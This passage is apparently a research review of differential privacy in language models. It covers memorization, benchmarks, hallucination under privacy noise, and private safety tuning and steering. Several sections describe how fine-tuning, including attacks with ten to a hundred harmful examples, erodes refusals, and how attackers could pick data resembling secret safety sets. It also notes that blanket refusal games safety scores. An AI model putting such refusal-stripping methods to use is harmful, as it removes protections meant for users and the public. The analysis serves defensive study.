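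For a fixed amount of compute, larger batches with fewer steps led to less memorization. Combining a lower learning rate with more compute also reduced memorization. Hu and colleagues used these patterns to design a procedure for choosing among models that are useful enough, and it consistently picked models that memorized less than the most useful one did.

These results also make it risky to use ε as a safety standard. Even if a regulator tests a model with ε = 8 and finds that it leaks little, another model with ε = 4 may leak more. The regulator would have to test each model, or at least set rules for the training settings as well as for ε.

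### Benchmarks for private models

Two benchmarks from 2024, PrivLM-Bench and LLM-PBE, were early attempts to standardize such tests. PrivLM-Bench tested privately fine-tuned models with extraction attacks, membership inference and attempts to recover text from their internal numerical representations. LLM-PBE covered privacy risks from pretraining through fine-tuning to everyday use. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes PrivLM-Bench for not considering how the fine-tuning data relates to the pretraining data.

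For their own benchmark, they fine-tuned models whose pretraining corpus is public, mainly Pythia 1B, on text from the same sources as that corpus and on text unlike it. The table gives the membership scores, averaged over four fine-tuning methods. In the stronger attack, the attacker fine-tunes a second copy of the model on similar data for comparison. In the weaker attack, the attacker compares the model only with the original pretrained version.

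| Attack and data | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, similar text | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Stronger, different text | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Weaker, similar text | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Weaker, different text | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

At ε = 8, the stronger attack did much better than the 58% that Du and colleagues measured, so their figure may be low partly because their attack was weak. Text similar to the pretraining data was somewhat easier to detect, even when it was not itself in that data.

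Marek and colleagues recommend budgets below 0.1, but their evidence for this has a problem. If the seen and unseen texts are a random split of the same data, exchanging one text for another removes one record and adds one, which costs at most 2ε. Apart from a tiny contribution from δ, the membership score then cannot exceed

e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε))

At ε = 0.1 this limit is 0.55, well below the measured averages of 0.61 and 0.64. Something other than permitted leakage must have raised the scores, such as a difference between the two sets of text or a mismatch between the training procedure and the privacy calculation. The benchmark also doesn't settle which fine-tuning method is best. Marek and colleagues favour LoRA, whereas Du and colleagues favour full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues also describe prefix-tuning in one place as the method most vulnerable to extraction and in another as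 the least vulnerable.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to avoid mismatched texts in tests of pretraining data. It takes a version of a model saved partway through training and compares text already used in training with text scheduled for later. Both come from the same corpus, so dates and subjects should not reveal which texts the model was trained on. The paper applies this method to about six published attacks on Pythia and OLMo models, none of them trained with DP. The method needs public data and saved intermediate versions, and Google has not published VaultGemma's data.

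Some organizations that want to share text instead of a model train a generator on sensitive records with differential privacy and release its output. *SynBench* (2025) evaluates the quality of such text from generators with one to eight billion parameters and runs membership attacks on it. Quality fell as the private data became less like the generator's pretraining data, and the attacks found some signs of membership even under strict privacy budgets. *SynBench* also warns that results look too good if the generator has already seen some of the "private" records in ordinary pretraining.

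None of the three newer benchmarks lists refusals or harmful answers among its main measures. Marek and colleagues mention only privacy and performance when they describe PrivLM-Bench and LLM-PBE, but either might also include safety questions. They found no noticeable decline in how well their privately fine-tuned models predicted unrelated text, but a model can become worse at refusing harmful requests without such a decline.

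## How differential privacy changes what a model knows and can be made to show

A model that gives the wrong birthplace for a scientist may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned it and failed to retrieve it. In either case, it made up a town when it could have said that it didn't know. Capability elicitation, which uses prompts, examples or further training to find out what a model can do, helps with only some of these problems.

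| Problem | What elicitation can change |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Nothing, unless the prompt or the new training supplies the fact |
| The model learned the fact but does not show it | Better prompts, worked examples or time to reason can bring it out |
| The model gives a wrong answer in place of a missing fact | Training may get it to admit ignorance, but the fact stays missing |

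Ordinary accuracy scores count all of these as errors. VaultGemma's low trivia score therefore does not show whether DP kept the answers out of its weights or only made them harder to retrieve.

### Missing facts and unrecalled facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a test on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question, without reasoning first. The fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To count as known, the model also had to answer four ordinary questions about the fact, two of them reversed (for example, which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club, instead of where Oasis played its first show).

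The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them directly. When reasoning models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled, and only 5–20% of those they had not encoded. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports a similar split when models were given the first token of the answer. This fixed about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also fix, and 27–34% of the rest. Some of the successes in the second group may be due to the first token giving away part of the answer.

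When a large model trained without DP fails to recall a rare fact, it has usually still encoded it. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages, but directly recalled only 63.3% of those. Small models encode far less. Gemma 3 1B had failed to encode 85% of all the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. VaultGemma also has one billion parameters, so it would probably lack most of these facts even without DP. Calderon and colleagues did not test VaultGemma, so it is hard to say how much of its trivia gap elicitation could close.

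### Learning new facts with DP

Fine-tuning offers a cleaner comparison, because researchers can choose facts that the model has not seen. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-J 6B, an open model whose pretraining data ends in 2020. They fine-tuned low-rank adapters on 231 newer Wikipedia articles about science and 124 about AI, mostly on products and models that did not exist before 2020. They mixed in 20,000 other Wikipedia articles, since DP needs large batches. The AI articles overlapped on purpose, so that a private model could learn about a subject from more than one record. Several mention DeepSeek, for example.

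After training, each model received an article's title and wrote the article. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, split the result into single claims and checked them against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports, so a true claim that it doesn't mention counts as an error.

| GPT-J 6B | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
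| Fine-tuned on other Wikipedia articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the new articles, no DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| The same with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| The same with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

On AI topics, the model with ε = 8 did slightly worse than GPT-J had done before it saw the articles. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this is either chance or a sign that the noise drowned out the new material. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning can lower the AI score even without DP, as it did when the articles were unrelated (second row of the table). Compared with that row, the new articles added 7.4 points without DP, 3.5 at ε = 16 and 1.3 at ε = 8. These differences are rough, since the model in that row made only one pass through its data and the others made 15 or 20. But they suggest that the private models learned less from the new articles and still wrote about the topics.

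When the researchers compared only the worst article on each topic, three of the four differences between the private models and the non-private one were statistically significant. The difference on AI topics at ε = 16 was not (p = 0.079 on a t-test). Counting every generated article as a separate observation makes all four significant, but this overstates the evidence because several of the articles share a topic.

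Five computer science students then rated claims about 30 of the AI topics. On half of these topics, both the non-private model and the ε = 16 model had automated scores of at least 50%, and on the other half both scored below 50%. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Topics | True, no DP | True, ε = 16 | In the source, no DP | In the source, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automated scores | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
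| Lower automated scores | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The students found much less support for the private model's claims, even though both models had scored in the same range on the automated measures. The automated checker also agreed poorly with the students about support, with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated scores may therefore understate the harm from DP, although 30 topics is a small sample.

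The private models repeated some of their errors across separate attempts. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the non-private model identified it as a model but got its purpose wrong, while both private models described a video game. On both sets of topics, the ratio of repeated true claims to repeated false ones fell as ε got smaller. Checking whether a private model repeats an answer is therefore a poor way to catch what it has made up.

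The models kept the facts they had learned before fine-tuning. On 250 articles from GPT-J's pretraining data, the two private models scored 29.5% and 30.6%, compared with 30.4% for the non-private model and 29.7% for the original. For a hospital that fine-tunes an ordinary model with DP, the main danger is that the model will learn little from the hospital's records and invent the rest.

### Facts in a privately pretrained model

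Ramesh and colleagues found a larger loss when they ran the same test on VaultGemma, comparing the articles it wrote from titles with those written by ordinary models.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Other Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

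All the differences between VaultGemma and the other Gemma models were significant. As with the earlier benchmarks, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of DP, because each of the other models also differs from VaultGemma in size or training data.

The most informative comparison is with GPT-2 XL, whose training data predates the science articles and excludes Wikipedia. It therefore reached 39.1% through general knowledge and safe statements. VaultGemma very probably trained on the articles but did no better. The two models' scores did not differ significantly across all responses (p = 0.752), and GPT-2 XL was slightly but significantly ahead on the worst response per topic.

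On AI topics, VaultGemma beat GPT-2 XL by more than 15 points. We would expect this contrast from DP if the number of sources matters. Many web pages discuss ChatGPT, but few discuss follicular drug delivery, one of the science topics. Ramesh and colleagues did not count the pages, so this is an inference.

### How noise produces false statements

A model that learned less might state falsehoods instead of writing less or staying vague. To see why, Ramesh and colleagues built a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the word before it. Its facts all have the form person, food, place. With 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places, there are 25,000 possible statements, and they declared 2,000 of them true. They drew 200 training examples from the true statements, counted how often each word followed another, and turned the counts into probabilities. They then generated 3,000 statements with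 the model and counted the false ones.

Suppose the training data mentions Anna three times, always with rice. Without noise, the model always follows "Anna" with "rice". The private version adds Laplace noise to the count of every possible word pair, including pairs that never occurred, and sets negative results to zero. Each example contains three transitions, so a privacy budget of ε requires a noise scale of 3/ε.

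At ε = 1, the noise on each of the other 24 foods is positive half the time, and then averages 3. Together those foods get a count of about

24 × ½ × 3 = 36

while rice keeps a count of between three and four. Its probability falls from 100% to about 9%, and the model now usually names a food that has nothing to do with Anna. At ε = 10, the other foods get about 3.6 in total and rice keeps about 45%.

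The model's rate of false statements rose steadily with the noise. Repeating some of the true training facts ten times also distorts the probabilities, but it modestly reduced false statements. A distortion is therefore harmful when it moves probability from true continuations to false ones. Untargeted noise tends to do this because far more continuations are false than true.

DP-SGD adds noise to gradients, not counts, so the bigram model is only an analogy. But the private versions of GPT-J did spread their probability over more tokens. The smallest number of next tokens that together hold 90% of the probability grew as ε got smaller, and so did the effective vocabulary size, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the prediction. A model that divides its probability evenly among eight tokens has an effective vocabulary size of eight.

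The flattening also occurred on articles from GPT-J's pretraining data, where it did not cause more errors. Ramesh and colleagues think this is because the candidates mostly kept their order there. At ε = 16, the private and non-private models' sets of likely tokens overlapped by 0.71 on old articles and 0.62 on new ones. The lower overlap on new articles is weak evidence that noise promoted false answers, since the two models would also differ there if only one had learned the facts.

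Lowering the temperature, a setting that makes sampling favour the most probable tokens, undoes some of the flattening but leaves the tokens' ranking unchanged, so it can help only if the right answer still ranks near the top. Ramesh and colleagues reduced the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 in a check on the science articles that used a smaller grading model. The score rose from 52.6% to 56.3% without DP and from 49.8% to 53.2% at ε = 8. Both models gained about the same amount, so the gap of roughly three points remained. This suggests that the private model lacked some of the facts, and was not just spreading probability over too many tokens.

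### How often a private model must see a fact

Ramesh and colleagues also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, to find out how often a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it under DP. They split 30 facts into six groups of five, repeated each group at a different frequency, from one to 60 times per pass through the data, and trained for 15 passes. They counted a group as learned when the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least one half.

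| ε | Repetitions per pass that pretrained GPT-2 needed |
|---|---|
| No DP | 1 |
| 1,311 | 7 or 30 (the paper gives both) |
| 30 | 60 |
| 13 or less | Not learned at 60 |

The paper gives two numbers for the pretrained model at ε = 1,311, 7 and 30, a few sentences apart in the same paragraph. The appendix text defines the threshold but repeats neither number. Seven seems more likely, because the paper uses it to contrast the pretrained model with a randomly initialized GPT-2, which needed 30. The randomly initialized model learned nothing at the stricter budgets.

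At ε = 13, the model did not learn a fact even after seeing it 900 times (60 copies in each of 15 passes). The noise prevented this learning, although the privacy guarantee would have allowed it. The guarantee covers each copy separately and sets no useful limit for 60 copies.

However, these thresholds are a poor guide to a model like VaultGemma, which learned many facts at ε = 2. The experiment had only 580 training sentences per pass and a batch size of 64. At ε = 13, the noise-to-batch ratio was 0.7/64, or about 0.011, which is roughly 9,000 times VaultGemma's. With a large corpus, the same ε requires far less noise per example. Hu and colleagues found that even on a fixed dataset, models with the same privacy budget can memorize very different amounts, so no value of ε corresponds to a fixed number of repetitions. Stricter privacy probably does require more repetition in other models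 too, especially those trained from scratch.

### Ways to restore performance

Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, can show a model what kind of answer to give, but it does not make up for missing facts. VaultGemma fell far behind Gemma 3 1B on the trivia test even though Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave each model five examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning restores some skills almost completely. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B on the same tasks without DP. VaultGemma then sorted news stories by topic with 88.7% accuracy, against 89.6% for Gemma 3 1B, and the two were also nearly equal at picking out personal details from a passage. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, VaultGemma stayed 20 points behind. Clipping the gradients without adding noise reduced that gap to 14 points, so at least part of it came from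 the training settings rather than a permanent limit of the private model.

All three tasks put the necessary information in the prompt, so success on them does not mean that fine-tuning restored any facts. The same caution applies to an early success of private fine-tuning. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned ordinary GPT-2 models to turn structured data into sentences, a task a model can do well by rewording the facts it is given. At ε = 6.8, the largest model scored 43.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, compared with 48.1 for the non-private baseline.

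Applying DP twice reduces accuracy much more than applying it once. When Noor and colleagues also fine-tuned with DP, at ε = 5, VaultGemma's accuracy on news topics fell to 47.8%, while Gemma 3 1B's was 74.7%. Guessing among the four topics would give about 25%. This supports the common practice of starting private fine-tuning from an ordinary pretrained model, if the pretraining data does not need protection.

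The most direct remedy for missing facts is retrieval, which finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. There seems to be no published test of VaultGemma with retrieval. The model was trained on sequences of only 1,024 tokens, which would leave little room for documents, and its weaker language skills might limit how well it used them. Private documents, unlike public ones, would also need further protection, such as DP noise in the choice of output tokens. Ramesh and colleagues cite work by Joo, Koh and Jung (2026) in which this noise increased false statements in retrieval systems, apparently through a similar flattening.

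Training a private model to say "I don't know" could lead it to invent fewer answers, even about facts that cannot be recovered. Ramesh and colleagues did not test this, but they expect such training to reduce the problem without eliminating it.

### What DP can keep from being elicited

For a single record, DP gives a stronger assurance than any of these experiments could, because post-processing extends the guarantee to everything an attacker does with the finished model. Suppose one sequence in VaultGemma's corpus describes a laboratory trick that appears nowhere else. Whether the attacker uses prompts, reasoning time, fine-tuning on other data or an elicitation method not yet invented, the chance of getting the trick is at most 7.4 times what it would be with a model trained without the sequence, plus the tiny δ.

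The differential privacy guarantee for a single sequence does not extend to a whole subject. If 1,000 sequences cover a hazardous part of virology, group privacy turns ε = 2 for each sequence into ε = 2,000 for the group. The limit on how much the group can change the probability of an outcome is then a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰, which has 869 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, a limit that large rules out nothing. A more exact calculation might give a smaller number, but a model trained with DP is still meant to learn what many records have in common.

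DP might still weaken some hazardous knowledge in practice, because the specialized details of a subject are usually rarer than its basics. But it would weaken equally rare facts about medieval music just as much, and the model could still learn a dangerous detail repeated on a few dozen pages. An attacker could also fine-tune the model on virology texts, which the guarantee for the original corpus does not cover.

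A developer could in theory apply DP to a whole subject by treating all the virology pages as one record. Training would then have to combine their gradients and clip the total, so that the whole subject had no more influence than a single page has now. But the developer would first need to identify every virology page in the corpus. It would then be simpler to delete those pages, and training on the rest would need no noise.

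## Safety fine-tuning combined with differential privacy

A developer can apply DP before, during or after safety fine-tuning, and each choice protects different people. Private pretraining protects people whose text is in the web crawl. Private safety tuning protects the annotators and users whose judgements and conversations are used to train the model's behaviour. Private fine-tuning of a finished assistant protects the people in the new data, such as patients in a hospital's files.

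### Safety-tuning a privately pretrained model

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether safety fine-tuning works as well on a privately pretrained model as on an ordinary one. VaultGemma is the obvious candidate for such a test, but Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues describe only a pretrained model, without any training to follow instructions or refuse requests. No safety-tuned version appears to have been published since.

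One prediction is that safety tuning would work less well. Preference training multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so a private model might start out too far from refusing. This is probably a small problem. Suppose every answer either refuses or complies, and the reward model scores refusals higher by a margin m. At the optimum,

odds of refusing after training = odds before × exp(m/β)

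A model that initially refuses one request in 1,000 needs m = 11.5β to refuse 99% of the time. If it starts at one in 10,000, it needs 13.8β, only a fifth more.

Safety fine-tuning depends on the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If a privately trained model represents "how do I kill a Python process" and "how do I kill a person" in nearly the same way, training it to refuse one also makes it refuse the other. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma nearly matched Gemma 3 1B at sorting news stories by topic, which is similar to recognizing that a request is about weapons. But it did much worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a skill that may be needed to spot a disguised request.

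The competing prediction is that DP makes little difference, because harmful requests have common features that a private model can still learn. This fits some measurements by Guo and colleagues of how sensitive a non-private model's refusals were to small changes in its weights. The single most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the sensitivity, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. A behaviour that depends on so few directions may not need the rare facts that DP tends to remove, though nobody has checked this on a private model.

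A good test would compare VaultGemma with a model of the same size trained on the same data without DP, and with a weaker model, also trained without DP, that matches VaultGemma's benchmark scores. The second comparison would show whether DP does any harm beyond making the model less capable. The test should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score.

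### Protecting the people behind preference data

Preference data can be very personal. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The message contains no name, but its combined details could identify the writer.

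Much of the research on private preference training protects only the label that records which answer the annotator preferred, often by flipping some labels at random. To protect the user, differential privacy has to cover the whole record, including the prompt and both answers.

In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) made every stage of RLHF private. They divided the data into three parts and used low-rank adapters throughout.

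1. Fine-tune the model on example answers from part one with DP-SGD.
2. Train a reward model on the comparisons in part two, also with DP-SGD.
3. Train the model to score well on the reward model, using prompts from part three and a private version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Each person contributes to only one part of the data, so the finished model has the same ε as a single stage. The reward model has to be private because the noise added in the third stage hides only the influence of single prompts in part three. A reward model trained without privacy protection would carry information about all the comparisons in part two into every gradient.

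Wu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 models. In the harder of their two tasks, the models summarized Reddit posts, and a reward model trained without DP scored the summaries.

| Model | ε = 1, after stage 1 | ε = 1, after stage 3 | ε = 4, after stage 1 | ε = 4, after stage 3 | No DP, after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.76 |
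| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.06 | 1.49 |

At ε = 1, reinforcement learning left every model worse than it was after the first stage. At ε = 4 it helped, but GPT-2 Large gained only 0.54 points, compared with 0.95 without DP. On the easier task, completing film reviews in a positive tone, GPT-2 Large scored 3.20 at ε = 4 and 3.32 without DP.

Cho and Sun designed their method to avoid making the model worse. They apply DP only to the reward model, which chooses among several answers written by an existing assistant. The noise never reaches the assistant's weights, so the worst outcome is a poor choice among answers it could have given anyway. They tested the method with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, which cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it outperformed earlier private methods at every privacy budget they tried. Its effect on safety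 depends on how often the assistant already refuses harmful requests. If the assistant refuses a harmful request 5% of the time, a set of 16 answers has only a 56% chance of including a refusal.

*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the optimizer, replacing DP-SGD with DP-AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. It uses DP-AdamW with both DPO and PPO. With DPO at ε = 3, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.88 when trained with DP-AdamW and 1.69 with DP-SGD.

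There are several reasons to doubt these results. DP-SGD was also behind when neither optimizer used DP (1.65 against 1.87), so most of the advantage may be unrelated to privacy. The score at ε = 0, which should prevent any learning from the data, was 1.60, higher than the 1.49 at ε = 1. The privacy calculation is also unclear, because the paper explains that the moments accountant does not directly apply to its way of sampling batches but later lists it as the method used. The printed algorithm also clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each example's gradient.

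Neither Wu and colleagues nor Chen, Tang and colleagues measured safety. Chen, Tang and colleagues used a reward model to score answers to 300 prompts covering factual knowledge, reasoning, summarization and creative writing. A model could do well on all of these and still answer harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb.

### Private steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing text. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. *PSA* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a private version of this method.

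1. Collect prompts that each have a desired and an undesired answer.
2. Run both answers through the model and subtract the activations at the last token.
3. Clip and scale each difference so that its length is at most 1.
4. Average the differences and add normally distributed noise to every coordinate.
5. Add the result to the layer's activations whenever the model writes.

The noise has standard deviation

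σ = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε)

where n is the number of examples and ε is the budget for one layer. Steering five layers uses five times that budget.

Goel and colleagues set σ to 0.02. The activations of Llama 2 7B have 4,096 coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of about 1.3, which is longer than the average difference can be. Steering can still work because the noise is spread over all directions and shifts the vector by only about 0.02 along any particular one.

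The experiments covered seven behaviours on four instruction-tuned models with two to seven billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, private steering did about as well as ordinary steering, and it consistently beat no steering on three of the models. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, out of ten, of Llama 2's free-form answers for three of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Examples | Total ε | No steering | Ordinary steering | Private steering |
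|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 408 | 4.7 | 7.86 | 7.98 | 7.88 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 290 | 6.6 | 4.74 | 4.94 | 5.42 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 2.3 | 6.12 | 6.50 | 5.92 |

Adding privacy therefore weakened steering's effect on refusal only slightly, partly because that effect was already small. The refusal vector also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.6 to 59.5 without noise and to 58.3 with it. The refusal test measures reluctance to answer, and the main experiments include no benchmark of harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the steered models refused the right requests.

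The privacy guarantee is also loose in its δ, which adds up over five layers to one divided by the number of examples. A δ that large would allow a method that publishes one example on average. Wu and colleagues chose a similar δ, but note that a smaller one would raise ε only slightly.

### Rare safety examples

In the steering formula, a behaviour with a tenth as many examples needs ten times as much noise for the same ε and δ. DP-SGD puts rare examples at a similar disadvantage within a single dataset. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. For instance, a gender classifier lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones.

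A rough calculation shows why this might also happen with safety data. Suppose k examples teach the same lesson, each enters a batch with probability q, and training takes T steps. If their clipped gradients all have length C and point the same way, they contribute a total of about kqTC in that direction. The noise there grows only to about σC√T, because random errors partly cancel. The ratio of signal to noise is

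kq√T / σ

With 100,000 comparisons, a sampling rate of q = 1%, T = 300 steps and a noise multiplier of σ = 0.7, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 2,500 for 10,000 ordinary refusals and 2.5 for ten examples about an unusual poison. These figures assume that the gradients within each group all point in the same direction, but real gradients agree much less. If only a tenth of each gradient points in the shared direction, the ratios fall to 250 and 0.25, and the noise exceeds the signal from the poison examples.

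DPO takes larger steps on pairs the model ranks wrongly, which helps a few difficult examples make up for their small number. Gradient clipping limits this extra influence.

No published study appears to have tested this on safety data, so the extension is an inference. The loss could be small if refusing is a general habit that a model learns from common examples. The model would probably lose most on lessons that common refusals do not teach, including when not to refuse, as with the question about the Python process.

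Developers can avoid much of the problem by training on user conversations with DP first, then doing ordinary safety tuning on examples their own staff invent. Those examples contain nobody's private data, so they need no DP. The later tuning also preserves the users' DP guarantee, because it post-processes a model that already satisfies DP.

### Private fine-tuning of an aligned model

A hospital that adapts an existing assistant to its own files trains the model on them after safety fine-tuning, and further training often weakens refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training low-rank adapters for seven chat models on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Single-task datasets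 mostly changed compliance by only a few points, although a set of mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model.

Deliberate attacks need very little data. *RefusalGuard*, a 2026 paper on preventing this damage, reports that attacks on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 72–79% of the time after adapter training on ten harmful examples.

Differential privacy (DP) offers no useful guarantee that fine-tuning will preserve a model's refusals, whether the data includes harmful examples or is entirely harmless. For 100 harmful examples at ε = 8, the simple group privacy formula gives ε = 800, which is too large to meaningfully limit their combined effect. Even for one example, the guarantee allows the probability of an unsafe model to rise by a factor of up to e⁸, or about 3,000. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 without the example, the upper limit with it is above 100%. Harmless data such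 as Alpaca probably weaken refusals through patterns shared by thousands of examples, which DP does not hide.

Any protection would therefore have to be shown experimentally, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares refusals after private and ordinary fine-tuning. More generally, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds no reliable way to certify that a model stays aligned after local fine-tuning, and recommends repeating the same safety tests after every update.

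There is some reason to think DP might help. *GradShield* (2026) lists keeping the weights close to the aligned model among the defences developers can use during fine-tuning. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, proved a limit for this approach:

safety gap after ≤ safety gap before + L × distance moved

The safety gap is how much worse the model predicts the desired safe answers than an ideal model would, and L is the maximum rate at which this gap can change as the weights move near the aligned model. Clipping limits how far the gradients can move the weights, but the added noise also moves them. With a clipping norm of C = 1, a noise multiplier of σ = 0.7 and a batch of 1,000, an adapter with ten million weights receives noise of length 2.2 at each step, while the averaged gradient has a length of at most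 1. DP could therefore move the weights further from the aligned model and weaken the limit on the safety gap. The actual damage may be smaller, because random noise barely moves the weights along the few directions that matter most for refusals.

A private model might also keep its refusals because it has learned little. Chen, Shen and colleagues found that holding the weights near the aligned model preserved its original training but limited improvement on the new task, though they measured prediction loss on general instructions, not refusals. A test of DP should therefore compare models that perform equally well on the new task. It should also repeat each run with several random seeds, because in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*, runs that differed only in their seed varied in harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

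DP would probably help most when a few harmful examples are hidden in a large dataset, since the noise can mask rare harmful examples as easily as rare protective ones. This could be useful to a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. It won't stop someone who downloads the weights to remove refusals, because they will train without DP.

When refusals weaken, developers may be able to repair them with little effort. Guo and colleagues restored them with a few safety examples. They also halved the success rate of attacks, without further training, by starting the model's answers with a fixed refusal-style phrase.

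### Safety data that resemble later training data

The choice of safety data may also affect how well refusals survive later fine-tuning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Llama 2 base models on general instruction data and safety examples. They ranked 7,700 safety examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the later fine-tuning data, then used either the 5,000 most similar or the 5,000 least similar. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers after the later fine-tuning.

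| Later fine-tuning data | 7B, most similar | 7B, least similar | 13B, most similar | 13B, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless list-style questions | 74.3 | 71.7 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 76.3 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 48.7 |
| Conversation summaries | 39.0 | 35.7 | 80.3 | 70.0 |

Less similar safety data usually did better, but seven of the eight differences are no larger than five points, and in one comparison the more similar data did better. Five points was the median difference between random seeds in the study of seven chat models, so chance could explain many of these gaps. The amount of safety data seems to matter more. When the models trained on all 7,700 examples, the share of unsafe responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca fell to 32.3% for the smaller model and 38.0% for the larger one, lower than with either selection.

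Hsiung and colleagues argue that developers should keep their safety data confidential, because an attacker who has the data could choose similar examples to break the model's refusals. They describe this as dataset privacy, but unlike DP, it does not limit what the trained model reveals about any record in the dataset.

Neither protection hides what the safety examples have in common. An attacker looking for similar training data may need only that, and could learn some of it by seeing which questions the model refuses. Secrecy also doesn't stop an attacker from using openly harmful examples. In these experiments, 100 such examples were enough to make every model give unsafe answers to most harmful requests.

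## Small curated corpora compared with large ones

Keeping only the best pages of a web crawl removes most of its text, including most of the private text. The privacy of people mentioned on the remaining pages depends on how the developer chose those pages and how many times the model trains on each one.

### How developers build a curated corpus

Many developers select web pages with a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a web corpus of that name, trained one of its classifiers on 400,000 documents.

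1. Collect examples of good and bad pages. GneissWeb used equal numbers of each, and its good examples included synthetic text and pages that a language model had rated as educational.
2. Train the classifier to tell them apart.
3. Score every page in the crawl.
4. Keep the pages above a threshold, for example the top 10%.

The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, which may not be quality. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its "educational" score enough to pass the filter. These scores also don't account for personal information.

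Developers can also have a language model write the corpus. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took keywords from a web crawl and had Mistral 7B, an open model, write textbooks about them. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens and often included exercises. The researchers varied the intended audience to make the books less alike. They also had the same model rephrase existing web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers.

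A rephrased page can keep a phone number from the original. A chapter generated from a keyword has no source page to copy, but the model that writes it might still reproduce something it memorized in training.

### The phi models

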